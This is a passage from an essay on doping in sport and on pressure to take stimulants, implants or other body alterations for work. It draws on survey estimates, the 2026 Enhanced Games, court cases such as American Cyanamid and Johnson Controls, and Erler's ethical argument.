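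The estimates are in dispute. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) reported results from a second survey method used at the same two events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had an even chance of being true, so the average count should have been 2 if nobody doped and higher if anybody did. It was 1.80 at the World Championships and 1.95 at the Pan-Arab Games, which taken literally implies a negative doping rate. Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some respondents had ignored the instructions and picked a low number at random. After correcting for this, they estimated doping at 21.2% and 10.6%. They noted that most other surveys of elite athletes using indirect questions put the rate between 0 and 25%.

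Ulrich and colleagues replied that athletes might have lost count while adding up the true statements in their heads. A model that allows for both miscounting and deliberate undercounting gives estimates of at least 36.7% and 39.9%. They also noted that, on a control question about vitamins and other supplements, the second method put use at 8.6%, while the first gave about 70%, in line with earlier research on elite athletes.

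The supplement result is a strong reason to distrust the lower figures, but it doesn't prove that the higher ones are right. Ulrich and colleagues' own checks for dishonest or careless answers reduced the higher figures to at least 30% and 45%. Even the lowest estimates are far above the share of positive tests. All these figures are for 2011, and neither team claims to know how common doping is today.

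The game predicts widespread doping, but athletes may dope for other reasons, including orders or pressure from coaches and officials, and the survey did not record their reasons. If every athlete were in Ana's position, all of them would dope, but even on the highest estimate more than four in ten at the Pan-Arab Games did not. Some presumably have more to lose from doping, because they fear for their health or expect to be caught. Others may refuse to cheat, or refuse only as long as they believe their rivals are clean.

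Suppose both athletes are of this last kind, and beating a clean rival by doping brings guilt worth 4. The prize is still 10, the drug costs 2 and there is no productive gain. Doping against a clean rival now yields 10 − 2 − 4 = 4, which is less than the 5 from staying clean. Against a doped rival, doping still yields 3, while staying clean yields 0. Both athletes therefore stay clean if they trust each other to do so, but both dope if neither trusts the other, so a rumour that everyone dopes could lead everyone to dope.

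This restraint may be weaker outside sport. *Cosmetic Neurocognitive Enhancement and Healthcare Providers* (Gunter, 2015) cites a study in which male students judged taking drugs for sport more unethical than taking stimulants for better grades. A worker who sees nothing wrong with a stimulant is closer to Ana, for whom trusting a rival makes no difference.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026 a company called Enhanced held a competition in Las Vegas that allowed doping. Sprinters, swimmers and weightlifters could win $250,000 for an event and $1 million for beating a world record. According to the organisers, 38 of the 42 competitors doped under medical supervision (Muller, *Enhanced Games*, 2026). The organisers also reported that 91% took testosterone, 79% human growth hormone, 41% the blood-boosting hormone EPO and 62% stimulants such as Adderall (Reason, *The Enhanced Games Proved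 Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better*, 2026).

The organisers of the Enhanced Games had predicted several world records, but Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) reports one in 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the record, in a type of swimsuit that ordinary competitions ban. Quillette's *The Enhanced Games* (2026) attributes the record to the suit, citing research that found such suits improved elite performances by up to 5.5%. Gkolomeev was 2.9% faster than his official best from 2018, so the suit could account for the whole improvement, but nobody can say how much of it came from the drugs.

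Three athletes who said they were clean beat enhanced rivals. Fred Kerley and Tristan Evelyn won the 100-metre sprints, and Hunter Armstrong won the 50-metre backstroke. Weak fields explain these wins better than the winners' youth, which *Reason* gives as the main cause. Each winner was only the second youngest in the race, and the youngest finished fifth, fourth and third. All three winners were slower than their personal bests, and Kerley's 9.97 seconds would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final (Mata, 2026, *Enhanced Games 2026*). Sky Sports notes that many competitors had retired or were arguably past their best, and that active athletes risked a ban from international sport by taking part.

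The victories therefore don't show that the drugs fail. The rivals in the game are equal, but Kerley, a former world champion, had no equal in his race. To measure the drugs' effect, researchers would have to compare the same athletes with and without them, or assign the drugs at random. Reason reports that 13 athletes set 21 personal bests, on average 6.4 years after their previous ones, although Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) counts only 13 personal bests. These results suggest that the drugs can offset some of the effects of age. But the swimmer Sohib Khaled set personal bests without drugs, and others may have trained harder because of the money.

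The organisers had also cut the drug programme from 20 weeks to nine. Scientists know little about the effects of many of these drugs on elite performance because bans have discouraged research, as the sport scientist Kagan Ducker says in McDonald's *Sport or circus?* (2026).

The event is even weaker evidence about competitive pressure, because the athletes chose to enter a contest that welcomed doping and could compete clean if they preferred. Ducker objects instead to the prizes, comparing them to offers of money that lure poor people into medical research. The money does seem to attract top swimmers. Armstrong says that eight members of the US national swimming team, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked him how to enter the next Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). They may not want to dope, since Armstrong was paid for racing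 clean.

### Stimulants at university and at work

Nobody tests lawyers or students for drugs after a good performance, so evidence about their use comes mostly from self-reports. *Non-medical use of prescription stimulants among US college students* (McCabe, Knight and colleagues, 2005), one of the larger American surveys, covered 10,904 students at 119 colleges in 2001. In the previous year, 4.1% had used a prescription stimulant without medical need, but the rate at individual colleges ranged from zero to 25%. It was higher at colleges with more competitive admissions, as would be expected if competition encourages use. It was also higher among students with lower grades and among members of fraternities and sororities, so some users may have been trying to catch up after neglecting their work, and others may have wanted the drugs for parties.

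The figure was much higher in a 2008 online poll by the journal *Nature*, in which one in five of about 1,400 respondents from 60 countries said they had taken drugs without medical need to improve concentration, focus or memory. Readers who had tried such drugs were probably more likely to respond, so the poll can't be used to estimate the rate among scientists or any other profession.

Amateur athletes report using drugs to improve mental performance about as often as physical performance. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes a survey by Dietz and colleagues of about 3,000 triathletes, which also used indirect questions. In the previous 12 months, 13.0% had taken illicit or banned substances to improve physical performance, and 15.1% had taken illicit or prescription substances to improve attention, memory or other mental performance. Most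 recreational triathletes presumably work or study, but the figures don't show whether they took the drugs for work, study or racing.

Gunter cites a national survey of American physicians in which more than half received requests for enhancement at least monthly, and more than one in ten received them daily. The survey covered medical enhancement in general, so it doesn't show how many patients wanted help with their work. Many students don't need to ask a doctor for stimulants. Gunter also cites a study in which 61% of college students diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said they had passed on their stimulants to others. A doctor's refusal or a high pharmacy price may therefore do little to make joining the competition harder or more expensive.

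These figures don't measure what share of users are responding to competition. A student who takes Adderall before an exam may be worried about competing with her classmates, failing the exam or facing her parents. Gunter observes that people who ask for cognitive enhancement feel a mismatch between the demands on them and their own resources, but someone with too much work and no rivals would feel that too. The *Nature* poll's question about children came closer to measuring competitive pressure. A third of respondents said they would feel pressure to give their own children such drugs if other children at school were taking them, though people may misjudge what they would do in a hypothetical case.

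Answers about past use are also unreliable, and a doping study suggests how large the error can be. Petróczi and colleagues describe how German elite athletes were randomly assigned to answer either a direct or an indirect question about doping. When asked directly, 0.2% admitted doping, compared with 6.8% when the method hid their answers. For illegal drugs, both methods gave about 7%, so the athletes seem to have concealed mainly what could end their careers. Pilots and controllers who could lose their medical clearance for taking a stimulant have a similar reason to deny using one in a survey.

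## Cases in which people were pressed to alter their bodies or take drugs for work

Unlike most surveys, court records and sworn testimony often show who wanted a person to take a drug and what she would have lost by refusing. Athletes, pilots, factory workers and nurses have described what a coach or an employer wanted them to do to their bodies, and judges have ruled on some of their complaints. Only the pilots took drugs to stay alert, so theirs is the only clear case of cognitive enhancement. The other cases show how employers have made such demands and what happened to people who refused.

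### Doping on orders

From 1974 the East German government ran a secret doping programme, State Plan Theme 14.25, for its elite athletes. Coaches and doctors gave them anabolic steroids, mostly a pill called Oral-Turinabol. Estimates of the number of athletes involved run to about 10,000. Many were teenage girls whose coaches told them the pills were vitamins. The girls couldn't refuse a drug they didn't know they were taking, so in Erler's terms this was compulsion.

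Athletes who knew about the doping could refuse, but refusing could end their careers. The East German cross-country skier Antje Misersky turned down steroids in 1985 and had to leave the sport. Her father, a ski coach who also opposed the doping, lost his job. She came back as a biathlete and won an Olympic gold medal in 1992, after German reunification.

Legal consequences followed only after reunification. In 2000 a Berlin court convicted Manfred Ewald, who had run East German sport, and Manfred Höppner, one of its leading doctors, as accessories to causing bodily harm. Both received suspended sentences. Germany passed compensation laws in 2002 and 2016, each giving victims a single payment of a little over €10,000. To qualify, an athlete had to show that drugs given to her by officials without her knowledge or against her will had seriously damaged her health. Someone in Misersky's position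 had no claim under these laws because they did not cover the loss of a place in the sport.

A compensation scheme for workplace enhancement could easily have the same gap, paying workers injured by an implant but not those who lost their jobs for refusing one. That risk exists even though a firm that offers adults a drug and information about it has little in common with a dictatorship that secretly doped children.

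The riders of the US Postal Service cycling team were adults who knew what they were taking. In 2012 the US Anti-Doping Agency published its decision against the team's leader, Lance Armstrong, with sworn testimony from 26 people, 11 of them his former teammates. Christian Vande Velde testified that in 2002, at Armstrong's flat in Girona, Spain, Armstrong told him in front of the doctor Michele Ferrari that he would have to follow Ferrari's doping programme to the letter to stay on the team. David Zabriskie, who had vowed never to take drugs after watching his father's addiction, testified that the team's director and one of its doctors pressed him in 2003 to use the blood booster EPO. He said he asked about the health risks, gave in, and broke down afterwards.

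The agency banned Armstrong for life and cancelled his results since August 1998, including seven Tour de France victories. Vande Velde, Zabriskie and other riders who had testified and were still competing accepted six-month bans, so riders who had given in to the pressure were punished too. In 2018 Armstrong paid the US government $5 million to settle a fraud claim over the team's sponsorship. The settlement did not compensate riders who had stayed clean and lost their places.

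The riders' case is closer to an employer requirement than the East German programme is, because the riders had contracts and depended on people who wanted them to dope. It differs in that doping already broke the rules of their sport, which should have made refusal easier. But the rules gave a clean rider no way to keep his place, and tests caught few of the many athletes who doped. A workplace ban on stimulants would likewise do little to protect an unenhanced worker if her manager wanted the staff to break it.

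### Pills for pilots

American combat pilots have used stimulants openly and under medical supervision. *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995) reports that 65% of surveyed pilots who took part in the 1990–91 Gulf deployment had used dextroamphetamine. ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* found that the tablets, known as "go pills", had become standard issue for long combat flights. The Air Force allows dextroamphetamine and modafinil only for certain crews in particular situations, according to Go Flight Medicine, an aviation medicine website.

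The Air Force's consent form for Dexedrine, a brand of dextroamphetamine, told the pilot that taking the drug was voluntary and that nobody could punish him for declining. It also warned that if he declined when the drug seemed to be needed, his commander could, on the flight surgeon's advice, find him unfit to fly the mission. Dawn's *US pilots are drugged, says report* (2002) described the same rule as a power to ban pilots who refused. Erler notes that missing combat missions can damage a pilot's career.

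Air Force officials replied in 2003 that a pilot could leave the pills behind or carry them without taking them. Both accounts can be true, because the form ruled out punishment but allowed grounding. A grounded combat pilot loses much of the purpose of his job, so on Nozick's test he is worse off than he expected to be. Whether that amounts to a threat depends on the commander's purpose, which may be to make the pilot take the pill or simply to avoid having an exhausted man alone in a fighter at the end of a nine-hour flight.

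Civilian employers could copy the arrangement. A manager could keep a promise never to discipline an air traffic controller for declining modafinil, yet still find her unfit for night shifts because she would be tired. A law that banned only punishment for refusal would leave her without a remedy. To protect her, it would also have to require the employer to look for another way of keeping her alert, such as a better schedule or a nap.

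The amphetamines that the US Air Force issued to pilots became widely known after a bombing on 17 April 2002. Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach, two American pilots who had received the drugs, were flying home from a mission over Afghanistan when they saw what looked like fireworks. The flashes came from Canadian soldiers at a night live-fire exercise at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar. Schmidt dropped a laser-guided bomb that killed four of the soldiers and wounded eight. The Canadian Board of Inquiry concluded that the soldiers had done nothing wrong.

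The pilots faced charges of involuntary manslaughter and up to 64 years in prison. Their lawyers said that the Air Force routinely forced pilots to take amphetamines (Buncombe, 2003, *US pilots in friendly fire case 'were given amphetamines'*). At a hearing that month, Umbach's lawyer argued that the pills might have impaired the pilots' judgement (Lawrence Journal-World, *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*). Both arguments helped the defence, and neither is good evidence of how the Air Force treated pilots who refused.

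A coalition investigation blamed the two men, and the Air Force decided against a court-martial. Umbach was reprimanded for leadership failures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. Schmidt was accused of failing to make sure his target was not friendly and disobeying an instruction to stand by, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2004 the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay by about $5,700. Because there was no trial, no court decided whether the drug had affected the pilots or how free they had been to decline it.

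The case raises the question of who is to blame for workers' mistakes. If a surgeon makes a fatal mistake on a stimulant that her hospital urged her to take, the hospital can point to the consent form she signed. On Olsaretti's account, her signature counts for little if she had no acceptable alternative. The comparison with the pilots is limited because a pilot on deployment, unlike a surgeon, can't resign. Armed forces can also order their members to accept medical measures, such as vaccines, that most civilian employers have less reason to demand.

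Military researchers are also studying devices. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes a $1.2 million project in which the Air Force and a start-up called Neurable are testing whether headphones with EEG sensors can track "cognitive fitness". The researchers will compare brain activity with performance on tasks such as memory tests, with and without sleep deprivation. They hope alerts about changes in brain signals will teach service members to adjust their behaviour. The sensors may eventually be built into helmets or ear protectors.

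At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, psychologists had pilots fly simulated missions with and without electrical stimulation, including stimulation of the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain down the neck. On a simple reaction-time test, higher levels of stimulation made the pilots slightly slower. A level so low that the team had thought it had no effect made them faster, and the researchers plan to investigate why. *USAARL researchers help aviators fight fatigue* (Lagasse, 2025) quotes the team's leader, Amanda Kelley, as including air traffic controllers among the others who might benefit from such research.

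Neither project is known to have penalised anyone for refusing. An Air Force scientist says that participants in the Neurable studies are fully informed. The concern is about routine use later. James Giordano, a neuroethicist at the National Defense University, told Sternstein that service members must be able to opt in or out without penalty. Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, fears that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains don't respond to the training. Opting out may also be physically harder than it was with pills, because a pilot could skip a pill but must wear a helmet to fly.

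### Surgery to keep a job

In January and February 1978, a manager at American Cyanamid's pigment plant in Willow Island, West Virginia, met the plant's female employees in small groups. He told them hundreds of chemicals used there could harm a fetus. The company would therefore exclude women aged 16 to 50 from the departments that used them, unless they could prove they had been surgically sterilised. About 30 women worked at the plant, and he said only about seven jobs would be left for fertile women. Any other woman who had not had the operation by 1 May would lose her job.

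The D.C. Circuit's *Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union v. American Cyanamid Company* (1984) records that a company doctor and nurse came to the meetings and explained that such "buttonhole surgery" was simple and available locally. The company's medical insurance would pay for it, and the women could take sick leave.

Five women in the inorganic pigments department had the operation between February and July, and two others declined. In September, after postponing its deadline several times, the company narrowed the policy to that department and to one substance, lead. It moved the two women who had declined to other jobs and, after 90 days, cut their pay to the rate for those jobs. The five who had the surgery made their decision before they could know that the penalty for refusing would be lighter than the company had first threatened.

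The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects workplaces, accused the company of a wilful violation and proposed a fine of $10,000. It relied on the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep work free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Sterilisation can be a serious physical harm, but the parties disputed whether a policy that led women to choose it was a hazard.

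The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), an independent tribunal, heard the case. In *American Cyanamid Company* (1981), it held that Congress had been thinking of processes and materials that injure people directly as they work, such as dust, poisons and unsafe machines. By contrast, it attributed a woman's decision to be sterilised to "economic and social factors" that operated mainly outside the workplace. It also objected to the word "required", on the grounds that no employer can literally compel an employee to have surgery.

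The women's union appealed. Its best argument was that if the plant had exposed women to a chemical that made them infertile, they would have faced the same choice between sterilisation and quitting, and nobody would doubt that the chemical was a hazard. Judge Robert Bork, writing for the D.C. Circuit, replied that a law about chemicals does not automatically cover policies. He added that if the union were right, employers would be liable for any policy that gave workers an economic reason to do something harmful in their own time.

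The union had also conceded that the company could lawfully have announced that it would employ "only sterile women" in the department. Bork thought the only real difference between that announcement and what the company did was that the company had spelled out the option of sterilization and given information about it. If that difference made an employer liable, the employers that told their workers least about the choice would be the safest from liability.

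The comparison with the chemical is convincing about the harm, since the women would have lost the same thing either way. The court didn't deny this and called the choice "most unhappy", but said that Congress would have to extend the law. It accepted that the company couldn't reduce lead to a level safe for a fetus. Bork added that the case might be different if the company had offered sterilisation to avoid the cost of meeting the legal limit.

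Under this reasoning, safety law would give workers less protection from brain implants than from stimulation headsets, although implants are more drastic. If an employer required implants and workers had the surgery at an outside clinic, the requirement would resemble the sterilisation policy, and the general duty clause probably wouldn't cover it. A headset that sends a current through a worker's scalp at her desk acts on her directly while she works, as a chemical does, so an inspector could treat it as a hazard if it was likely to do serious harm. Bork's exception might help a worker whose employer handed out modafinil to get round a legal limit on working hours, because the drug would then be a substitute for obeying the law.

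Discrimination law produced a different result. In 1982 Johnson Controls, which made car batteries, began excluding women who could have children from jobs that exposed them to lead. Stone (1990) notes in *Fetal Risks, Women's Rights* that the policy covered women up to age 70 unless they had medical evidence of sterility, and that these were well-paid union jobs of a kind women had rarely been able to get. Mary Craig had herself sterilised to keep her job. Elsie Nason, who was 50 and divorced, earned less after the company transferred her. Donald Penney, who wanted to become a father, asked for leave to lower the lead in his blood, and the company refused.

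They and their union sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. A federal appeals court upheld the policy as a way to protect unborn children, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc* (1991). The company had restricted fertile women but not fertile men, despite evidence that lead also harms men's reproductive health. Title VII allows an employer to select by sex only if sex affects the ability to do the job, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. The Court held that decisions about the welfare of future children belong to their parents. The EEOC (1991), which enforces Title VII, then explained the decision to its staff in a notice for their compliance manual.

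The Willow Island women also sued under Title VII, and American Cyanamid settled. The argument in both cases was strong because the employers treated women and men differently. If Johnson Controls had demanded proof of sterility from men as well as women, the demand would have been more intrusive but much harder to attack as sex discrimination.

An employer that wanted its whole staff to have implants would be in that position. The analogy fits some drugs better. The British medicines regulator warned in 2020 that modafinil may cause birth defects and that women should not use it during pregnancy. It can also make hormonal contraceptives less effective. A modafinil requirement would therefore be a greater burden on women who are or might become pregnant, and they might have a claim under sex discrimination law that their male colleagues would not have.

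### A vaccine and a hand scanner

In April 2021 Houston Methodist, a private non-profit hospital network in Texas, told its employees to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They could ask for a medical or religious exemption. Anyone else who refused faced unpaid suspension and then dismissal. 153 people resigned or lost their jobs. One of them, Bob Nevans, alleged that Texas made him repay his unemployment benefits on the ground that he had broken his employer's policy.

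Jennifer Bridges, a nurse, and 116 colleagues sued before the vaccination deadline, arguing that the hospital was forcing them to accept an injection or lose their jobs. Judge Lynn Hughes rejected the argument in June 2021, writing, "This is not coercion." He reasoned that Bridges could accept or refuse the vaccine, but would have to work somewhere else if she refused. Employers can fire people who disobey instructions about duties, offices or starting times, and the judge regarded the vaccine requirement as another such instruction, given to keep staff and patients safer. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit in *Bridges v. The Methodist Hospital* (2022), an unpublished opinion with little force as precedent.

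More than 100 people, many of them from the first case, later claimed a constitutional right to refuse the vaccine without penalty. In *Bridges v. The Methodist Hospital* (2025), the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because those rights protect people only against the state and those acting for it. Houston Methodist had given vaccines to the public under a federal programme, but it acted as a private employer when it required its staff to be vaccinated. None of the former employees alleged that they had requested an exemption and been refused.

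In Wertheimer's terms, Judge Hughes found no wrongful threat, because the hospital was entitled to demand vaccination, and thought the nurses had a reasonable alternative, because they could find other work. That alternative soon became much less useful, because in November 2021 the federal government issued a rule requiring vaccination, again with exemptions, at most health facilities that receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes. The Supreme Court allowed the rule to take effect in January 2022, and it lasted until 2023. A nurse who had left Houston for another hospital would have faced the same demand there. The nurses' situation resembles that of the accountant whose options disappear as one firm after another requires a stimulant, except that a regulator removed the nurses' remaining options all at once.

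Vaccines and enhancement serve different purposes. A hospital has a duty to protect its patients from infection, whereas a bank that wants sharper analysts is mainly protecting its profits. Drugs that keep surgeons or controllers awake fall somewhere in between. But Judge Hughes's reasoning about the employment bargain doesn't depend much on protecting patients, so if an order to accept an injection is comparable to an order to change offices, an order to take a tablet could be too.

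The judge noted in the ruling that Texas law protects an employee from dismissal for refusing an order only if the order was to commit a crime. Possessing modafinil without a prescription is a crime in the United States, so a worker whose manager handed her the tablets could rely on this protection until a doctor agreed to prescribe them.

Beverly Butcher, a coal miner with more than 40 years at Consol Energy, successfully objected to something far less intrusive, a hand scanner that his West Virginia mine introduced in 2012 to record attendance. Butcher, an evangelical Christian, believed that using it would give him the Mark of the Beast, the sign of the Antichrist's followers in the Book of Revelation. He brought a letter from his pastor and offered to report his hours to a supervisor or punch a time clock. JD Supra's *The Devil Is in the Biometric Scanner* recounts that the company responded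 with a letter in which the scanner's manufacturer argued that the mark goes only on the right hand or the forehead, so scanning the left hand would be harmless.

Butcher felt he had to retire. The EEOC sued on his behalf, and a jury found that Consol had violated Title VII. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in *EEOC v. Consol Energy, Inc* (2017). The verdict was worth $586,860, according to Baker Donelson's *Employers Be Wary of Judging Sincerely Held Beliefs*. Title VII requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice unless this would cause them undue hardship. Butcher's belief had to be sincere, but neither the company nor the court was entitled to judge whether it was correct. Consol had little basis for claiming hardship, because it already let two employees with injured hands type their numbers on a keypad.

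The scanner didn't alter Butcher's body, so the case shows that an objection can succeed without evidence of physical harm. A worker whose faith forbids her to have an implant could make the same argument. However, a keypad records attendance as well as a scanner does, whereas if an implant really made people more productive, every exemption would reduce the employer's output. The employer could therefore claim undue hardship more easily the better the enhancement worked.

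### Refusing without a recognised reason

Johnson Controls lost because it had treated women differently from men, and Consol lost because it had refused to accommodate a religious belief. No court in these cases recognised a general right to keep a job while refusing a change to one's body. Safety law gave nothing to the Willow Island women, who had suffered the gravest physical loss, while Butcher won without having suffered any. Houston Methodist offered exemptions to employees with medical or religious reasons, but a nurse who simply didn't want the vaccine had no ground the courts would accept. Disability law and statutes about implants add further grounds, but a healthy, secular worker who would rather keep her brain as it is still fits badly into most of these categories.

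Idaho has gone further than the courts. The Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Medical Freedom Act* (2025), which grew out of a narrower coronavirus law of 2023, defines a "medical intervention" to include a medical procedure, device or drug that alters a person's "health or biological function". That wording seems to cover modafinil and brain implants, but it might not cover a headset that only reads brain activity. With some exceptions, the Act forbids businesses to require such an intervention as a term of employment, and workers don't need to give a reason for refusing. It also forbids businesses to vary wages or other ongoing pay and benefits according to whether an employee has had one. That would rule out higher regular pay for enhanced staff, but not necessarily a one-off bonus.

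The Act has wide exceptions. An employer may require an intervention if federal law requires it, or if a job involves travel to a country that requires it for entry. Businesses that receive Medicare or Medicaid funding are also exempt from the ban on requirements, so a hospital like Houston Methodist could still require a vaccine, and perhaps a wakefulness drug for its night surgeons. The attorney general or a county prosecutor can take a business to court for violating the Act, but the enforcement clause doesn't mention lawsuits by workers. The Act also wouldn't help the saleswoman whose quota rises because her rivals are enhanced, since her employer has never asked her to take anything.

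## Is pressure to enhance wrong when the enhancement is safe?

Whether the law should help the saleswoman whose rivals take a drug depends on whether competitive pressure wrongs her. If the drug is dangerous, it is fairly easy to say that it does. Erler considers a safe, effective drug and concludes that the pressure alone gives the state no good reason to intervene.

He compares workers who refuse enhancement with "Neo-Luddites", people who reject most modern technology. He imagines one who wants an academic career but won't touch a computer. A university could kindly accept his application on paper, excuse him from email and have someone else type up his articles. But it would not wrong him by turning him down. The argument runs as follows:

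1. People who reject computers and mobile phones lose jobs and other opportunities, and society gives them no special protection.
2. This is acceptable, because the social benefits of the technology outweigh the badness of the pressure to use it.
3. Safe and effective enhancers would bring similar benefits, such as fewer medical errors, safer flights and faster research.
4. The right to bodily integrity rules out compulsion and most employer requirements, but not competitive pressure.
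5. Competitive pressure to use a safe and effective enhancer therefore doesn't justify special protection by itself.

Erler accepts that the pressure reduces people's freedom and that this counts against it. But a ban on enhancement would also reduce the freedom of people who want to enhance.

### Are computers a good precedent?

American law protects some people who refuse technology more than the first premise suggests. Beverly Butcher, the miner who refused the hand scanner, won because his objection was religious and a keypad would have worked just as well. He would probably have lost if the mine couldn't have run without the scanner. So the premise holds for secular objectors and for tools that are central to a job, which is enough to support most of the argument.

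Another objection is that society already tolerates too much pressure to use technology. Erler mentions computer users' eye and muscle problems, electronic waste dumped in developing countries, and employees whose bosses expect to reach them at almost any hour. He replies that these harms should be dealt with but don't make the pressure bad in itself. He recommends changing habits and negotiating with employers to limit calls at all hours. That is poor advice for a worker who can't afford to lose her job, because she has little bargaining power.

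Enhancers also differ from computers in that a drug enters the brain, whereas a computer affects it only through the senses. Erler thinks this is why it is wrong for most employers to require enhancers. He uses vaccination to explain why competitive pressure is different. An employer might be wrong to prefer vaccinated applicants without a good reason. But if an applicant refuses vaccines because of a factual mistake and is likely to need long sick leave as a result, the employer can reasonably prefer somebody else.

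This makes the employer's preference understandable, but the preference then differs very little from a requirement. Suppose a firm has 50 good applicants for one post and openly favours those who take a stimulant. An applicant who doesn't take it has almost no chance, even though nobody is required to. If the right to bodily integrity means the firm may not demand the drug, it is hard to see why the firm may achieve the same thing by announcing a preference. The argument works better for an employer who looks only at results and never asks how people achieved them.

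Workers can't leave a drug or an implant at the office as they can a laptop. *Projections and the Potential Societal Impact of the Future of Neurotechnologies* warns that very few studies have looked at people who use a brain-interfacing device for hundreds of hours a month, and calls for research on working weeks of more than 50 hours, kept up for years. An implant that is safe for a patient who uses it to send messages might not be safe for a trader who uses it all day, and competition would push the trader to use it for longer. Erler makes an exception for implants that hackers could break into, for instance to read or alter a person's memories, and would protect people even from competitive pressure to have one.

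Headsets put nothing permanent into the body. Erler and Müller suggest that making staff wear one to improve their focus may be no worse than making them attend a training course. But they also ask whether workers have a right to let their minds wander when they are bored. If so, requiring the headset could violate cognitive liberty, the claimed right to decide whether one's own mind is altered.

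### Who benefits?

An alert surgeon helps her patient even if every other surgeon is just as alert. But two salespeople who chase the same customers, or two law firms on opposite sides of a lawsuit, gain largely at each other's expense. If enhancement only helps people outdo their rivals, widespread use leaves society with nothing but side effects and the cost of the drugs. The comparison with computers then fails because there is no social benefit to outweigh the pressure, so the argument may work for surgeons but not for salespeople.

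Erler assumes for the sake of argument that enhancers work, but this currently rarely holds for rested workers, because today's drugs do so little for them. If people feel pressed to take a drug that doesn't work, he would start with a public information campaign. He also notes that there is little evidence that healthy people can take stimulants regularly without the effect wearing off.

Even when a drug makes workers more productive, the firm may keep the gain by raising its targets. The overall effect could still be positive, and the argument is about overall effects. But Erler himself says that a company's interest in profit matters less ethically than preventing deaths. He says this about employer requirements, though it seems just as relevant to competitive pressure, which is easier to justify in an operating theatre than in an investment bank.

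Workers would gain directly if enhancement kept them employable. *The ethical, legal and social issues of neuroergonomics in the workplace* predicts that some will feel compelled to enhance to compete with robots and AI as well as with colleagues. Erler counts this in favour of enhancement, because it might keep people from falling behind machines. The enhancer would have to be far stronger than modafinil, which won't help an analyst compete for long with software that keeps improving.

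### When no unenhanced career is left

Erler applies his conclusion even to pressure that nobody could reasonably be expected to resist. The 58-year-old accountant whose whole profession has adopted a stimulant has no acceptable way to refuse it, but Erler would give her no special protection if the drug is safe and useful.

The precedent of computers partly supports him, since people who refuse to use them are already shut out of many careers. The Amish escape most of the pressure because they live in a largely independent community and mostly don't want to join the wider society. The accountant has no such community, and she stands to lose more than someone who reluctantly learns to use a spreadsheet, because she has to change her body chemistry every working day to keep her job.

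Erler considers the objection that her circumstances are oppressive and gives two replies. First, people who oppose enhancement could still avoid it wherever possible and speak out against it, as Neo-Luddite authors do in books that Amazon sells. Second, how much they lose depends partly on how plausible their beliefs are. If a man's philosophy condemns friendship, being unable to avoid having friends doesn't make him oppressed.

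The second reply would require somebody to decide which beliefs are plausible, which the court in Butcher's case refused to do. The accountant may have no philosophy and no objection to other people taking the drug. She may simply prefer to work without it, and that preference is much less eccentric than a belief that friendship is wrong.

### Three exceptions

The argument applies only to enhancers with no other serious drawback. Erler describes three kinds of drawback that would justify protecting workers even from competitive pressure.

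The most obvious problem with pressure to enhance is danger to health. Long-term use of Adderall can cause addiction, psychosis, heart problems and even sudden death. He thinks it would be wrong to pressure doctors or air traffic controllers to take such a drug, even if the public benefited. If students needed it to keep up, a ban enforced by drug tests might be justified. Modafinil seems safer, but controlled studies of long-term use by healthy people are lacking. He answers the objection that nobody should have to be a test subject by arguing that people already accept some uncertainty about mobile phones, whose radiation the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011. The comparison is weak, as he partly concedes, because modafinil has known side effects that phones don't.

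A drug can also help people adapt to conditions they shouldn't have to accept. Many American companies give employees about three days off after a close relative dies. Suppose a safe drug lifted people's mood so well that companies cancelled this leave. Employees would lose the chance to mourn and would have to suppress feelings appropriate to their loss. Similarly, customer service staff who took a pill to stay agreeable towards even racist callers would lose some of their self-respect. Erler would forbid employers to pressure staff, directly or indirectly, into taking either drug.

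His other example of this kind is a "workaholic pill". It safely cuts the need for sleep to four hours a night and makes people want to work, but they lose interest in friends and family. A few ambitious employees take it, find a 120-hour week easy, and win the promotions. Others copy them, and eventually a week of 100 hours or more becomes normal. Here he would rely on legal limits on working time. He is less sure about a pill that halved the need for sleep without changing what people care about, and might accept it if people spent only part of the extra time working. In a competitive firm, though, it is unclear what would stop them from spending all of it on work.

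The third drawback is that an enhancement can harm workers' lives outside work without harming their health. A drug that sharpens concentration might not wear off until late at night, keeping its users from relaxing with their families. A waiter who takes a memory enhancer to keep track of orders might be tormented by memories he would otherwise have lost. These objections would no longer apply if the effects ended with the shift.

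These exceptions cover many enhancements. Amphetamines are too dangerous, modafinil's effects outlast a night shift and its long-term safety data are lacking, and implants require brain surgery. Erler says more evidence is needed to determine whether suitable enhancers exist or are close to being developed. For now, his argument mainly supports writing laws that name the actual harm, so that they can lapse if a better drug removes it.

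### Medical reasons and reasons of principle

Suppose a good enhancer arrives but is dangerous for a minority of people. Erler compares them to people with brittle bones, who risk injury by travelling to work. Society still lets people commute, but it pays disability benefits to those who can't find suitable work, and in certain cases it obliges employers to make reasonable adjustments. Erler would give people who can't safely enhance some of the same protections. He doubts that employers should have to ignore the better performance of enhanced applicants, so he leans towards compensating those who can't safely enhance.

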